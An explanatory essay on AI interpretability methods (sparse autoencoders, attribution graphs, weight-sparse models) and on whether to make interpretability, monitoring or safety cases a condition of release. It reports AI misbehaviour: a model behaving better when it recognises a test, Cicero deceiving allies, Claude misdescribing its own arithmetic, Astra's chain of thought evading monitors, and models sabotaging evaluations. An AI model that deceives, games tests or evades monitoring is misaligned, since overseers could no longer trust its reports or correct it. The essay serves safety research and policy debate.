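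The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. The team spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they chose because they looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so explaining how they handle brackets doesn't reveal what else they do.

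*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can individually explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers, far more than in an ordinary model. But someone who can explain each of a million weights may still not know what they do together.

Other developers make a language model pass its calculations through named concepts, as concept bottleneck models do. Guide Labs, a start-up, released such a model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. The model has about eight billion weights and builds each prediction from roughly 33,000 concepts named by people, about 100,000 that it learned itself, and a remainder that belongs to no concept. The company says it performs about as well as ordinary models trained on two to seven times as much text.

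If independent tests confirm that, this kind of readability involves a much smaller trade-off than weight sparsity, but it also explains less. People can see which concepts favoured a word, but an ordinary opaque network still calculates the concept scores. The remainder and the unnamed concepts can also carry information that nobody has identified, which is the same problem as leakage in image models.

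### Reading an ordinary model

Researchers can instead train an ordinary model and then look for concepts in its activity. At each token, a layer's activity is a list *x* of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features from a very long menu, and then to recover the original list from them:

$$f = \max(0, Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Vf + c$$

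Here *f* lists how active each feature is, and training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in recovering *x*, and λ sets the penalty for using features. Researchers name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. They can test the name by turning the feature up or down. In 2024, Anthropic found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned it up, the model's output referred to the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

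These features leave a lot out. Anthropic's features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer it studied. The same year, OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 and replaced the model's original activity with a reconstruction from those features. The model then performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the features missed much of what made GPT-4 better than weaker models.

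A list of active features also doesn't show how they lead to an answer. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace those steps. The researchers train a replacement for part of the model, made of features that read the activity at one layer and predict its effect on later ones. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, and remove the contributions that make little difference. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the graph had identified a real step.

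The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a successful graph showed only part of the mechanism. In a smaller research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. Reading one graph could take a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. Gao and colleagues add that the method doesn't fully explain how the model decides which earlier words to use, and that a clear graph covers only one prompt.

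The 65%, the half and the quarter measure different things, so no one can combine them into a single share of behaviour explained. A regulator who asked for "80% interpretability" would have to specify what the 80% is a share of.

### Internal evidence before release

Despite these gaps, developers have begun to use evidence from inside models when deciding whether to release them. In tests before its release in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found internal patterns linked to this suspicion, suppressed them and ran the tests again. The model misbehaved more often in some of the repeated tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. The original test scores couldn't have shown this. Anthropic treated the finding as one piece of evidence among many and released the model.

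Some checks on a model's internal activity work without explaining it. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists research on monitors that use this activity to detect and interrupt behaviour that violates policy. Such a monitor can be a simple classifier that has learned which patterns of activity accompany harmful requests, for example. In 2025, Google DeepMind found that simple classifiers detected harmful requests better than ones built on sparse autoencoder features, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. For an organisation that only needs to catch harmful requests, a measured detection rate matters more than a readable list of features.

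### Keeping the opaque parts small

A developer can reduce how much needs explaining by building a system from several models, with ordinary code passing information between them. People can then read what each model received and returned, even if they can't follow what happened inside it. Supporters of this approach object to replacing specialised models with one general model, such as DeepMind's Gato, which used the same weights to play games, caption images and control a robot arm. Merging models leaves fewer points where people can inspect the system, and users might not notice whether a product contains one model or five.

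Meta's Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, used a strategy engine to plan its moves and a language model to write messages to other players based on the plan. The plan was a short list of moves, so researchers could compare it with what Cicero told its allies. This made deception easier to investigate but didn't prevent it. Cicero played better than most of its human opponents. Other researchers later documented games in which it misled its allies, although Meta had tried to make it honest.

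This approach suits tasks that end in a decision. A welfare agency could have a language model extract dates and sums from a claimant's letters, ask staff to check each one against the letters, and apply the eligibility rules in ordinary code. The claimant could then see every fact and rule behind the result. The approach doesn't help much with drafting a discharge letter, because the writing is the task.

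Dividing a system also has drawbacks. If a claim passes through three models in turn and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only about 94% of the time. The rules also can't use a fact that has no field in the table. Developers can avoid losing such facts by letting the models exchange free text or long lists of numbers, but then people can read the code without understanding what passes through it.

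### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On a hard problem, a model may need to write down a result to use it later, so the text can contain part of the computation. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, Gizmodo reports.

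A model's account of its own method can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The attribution graph showed one path estimating the size of the answer and another working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Monitoring the chain of thought has also become less effective with GPT-6 Astra, which has more control than its predecessor over what it writes there. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides a second meaning in ordinary text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

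Astra also uses a looped transformer, which can run the same layers several times before producing a token, so more of the computation can happen without appearing in the text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

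In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published an open letter asking it to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. It agreed that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

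On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a condition for building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit on capability would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than explaining the model, since a monitor only has to notice misbehaviour.

To decide when a model has reached the limit, OpenAI would use perplexity, alongside other tests. For a text of *N* tokens,

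$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts two objections. Laboratories can't easily compare their values, and perplexity doesn't capture improvements that come from reasoning in steps. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

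### Whether to make interpretability a condition of release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for faster progress in interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He expected extremely powerful AI as soon as 2026 or 2027 and thought it unacceptable for people to know almost nothing about how it works. He wanted developers to have something like a medical scan that could reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power, and to use it before and after trying to correct the model. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

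His evidence included an experiment in which one team planted a hidden fault in a model and four others tried to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those three could also search the model's training data, while the team that failed had access to neither the data nor the model's internals. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving auditors deep access, but weaker evidence that the interpretability tools were essential.

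Amodei didn't ask governments to require such scans, because he considered the methods too undeveloped. He suggested that companies disclose how they use interpretability when they test models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that he has since proposed a testing regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI. He accepts the main reason for hope, that a deceptive model could behave perfectly in every test but its internal activity would be much harder to fake. But he doubts the tools, because they miss some of that activity, researchers can mislabel features, and failing to find signs of deception doesn't prove there is none. Researchers also have no confirmed examples of sophisticated deception to test their methods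 on. He recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

An extra safeguard helps more when it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal check also misses 20%. Together they miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they fail on the same models, in which case the internal check adds nothing. Interpretability is valuable here mainly because it may fail for different reasons than behavioural tests.

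Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest, since neither thinks current methods can certify a model as safe. Amodei is more hopeful that methods will soon be able to. Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture. If so, anyone who waited for a full explanation would never get one.

A strict requirement would also be slow and expensive to meet. If a regulator asked for attribution graphs of 10,000 prompts and each took three hours to read, reading them all would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years for one full-time researcher. At Anthropic's success rate, only about 2,500 of the graphs would be satisfying. Automation could reduce the time, but someone would have to check the automated readings. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality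 of an explanation, and a regulator would face the same difficulty.

Delay also keeps systems from people who would benefit from them, and a developer that waits alone may lose customers to less careful competitors. These drawbacks are a good reason not to demand a complete explanation, but a much weaker reason to skip a targeted check. A developer could be required to look inside the model for a few specified hazards, test what it finds by intervening on the model, and report how much of the relevant activity it couldn't explain. Afroogh and colleagues, who reject post hoc explanations as a way to win users' trust, also support technical work on what models actually compute.

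### Safety cases

A regulator could instead ask for a safety case like the one for the NHS chest X-ray system. A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why they consider their systems safe enough to develop or deploy. That explanation may or may not include an account of how the model works.

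Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters, and 2% of the drafts contain a wrong dose. If a pharmacist checks every draft and catches 95% of these errors, one letter in 1,000 will still contain a wrong dose. To justify using the model, the hospital would have to show that both percentages hold on its own wards, that nobody can send a letter without the check, and that one in 1,000 is no worse than the rate for letters doctors write themselves. It could show all of this without explaining how the model chooses its words.

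For models that might cause a catastrophe, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument. Explanation would play a different part in each:

| Argument | What the developer claims | What explanation could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The model isn't capable of causing the catastrophe | Little, since tests of ability are more direct |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model even if it tried | Monitors that use its internal activity |
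| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the catastrophe but won't | Evidence that its good behaviour isn't limited to tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model safe | Reasons to trust the adviser |

In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety case arguments for models that might sabotage the tests meant to assess them. It said that a full safety case would need far more detailed quantitative evidence.

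OpenAI set out guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026. They cover only the reinforcement-learning stage of training, not deployment. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, explains that the guidelines call for better training tasks, stronger isolation and live monitoring that can pause a run. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could teach it to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

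In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that they work by listing known risks. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. That would be a useful addition, since even a blocked attempt is evidence that the model is not trustworthy.

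By 18 November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company evaluates how easily it can monitor a model during training and before deployment, and accepts that its new requirements slow down releases.

A safety case that only the developer reviews may reflect the developer's optimism. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the partners well chosen but says the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it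 during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

The claim about detectable reasoning looks doubtful for Astra, at least when researchers instruct the model to avoid detection. Another assessor, Goodfire, will analyse models' internal activity, which could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Gao and colleagues suggest a related method, in which developers would train a weight-sparse model to mirror an ordinary one on a narrow subject such as deception, and use it to see what the ordinary model is doing. So far they have tried this only on four-layer models and simple coding tasks.

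Explanation matters most when a developer claims that a model could cause great harm but won't. Behavioural tests are weak evidence for that claim if the model can recognise them, so the developer should also have to show evidence from the model's internals that it behaves well for reasons that will still apply in real use. If the developer can't, it should drop the claim and base its argument on control instead, restricting what the model can do until the remaining safeguards would be enough even if the model misbehaved.
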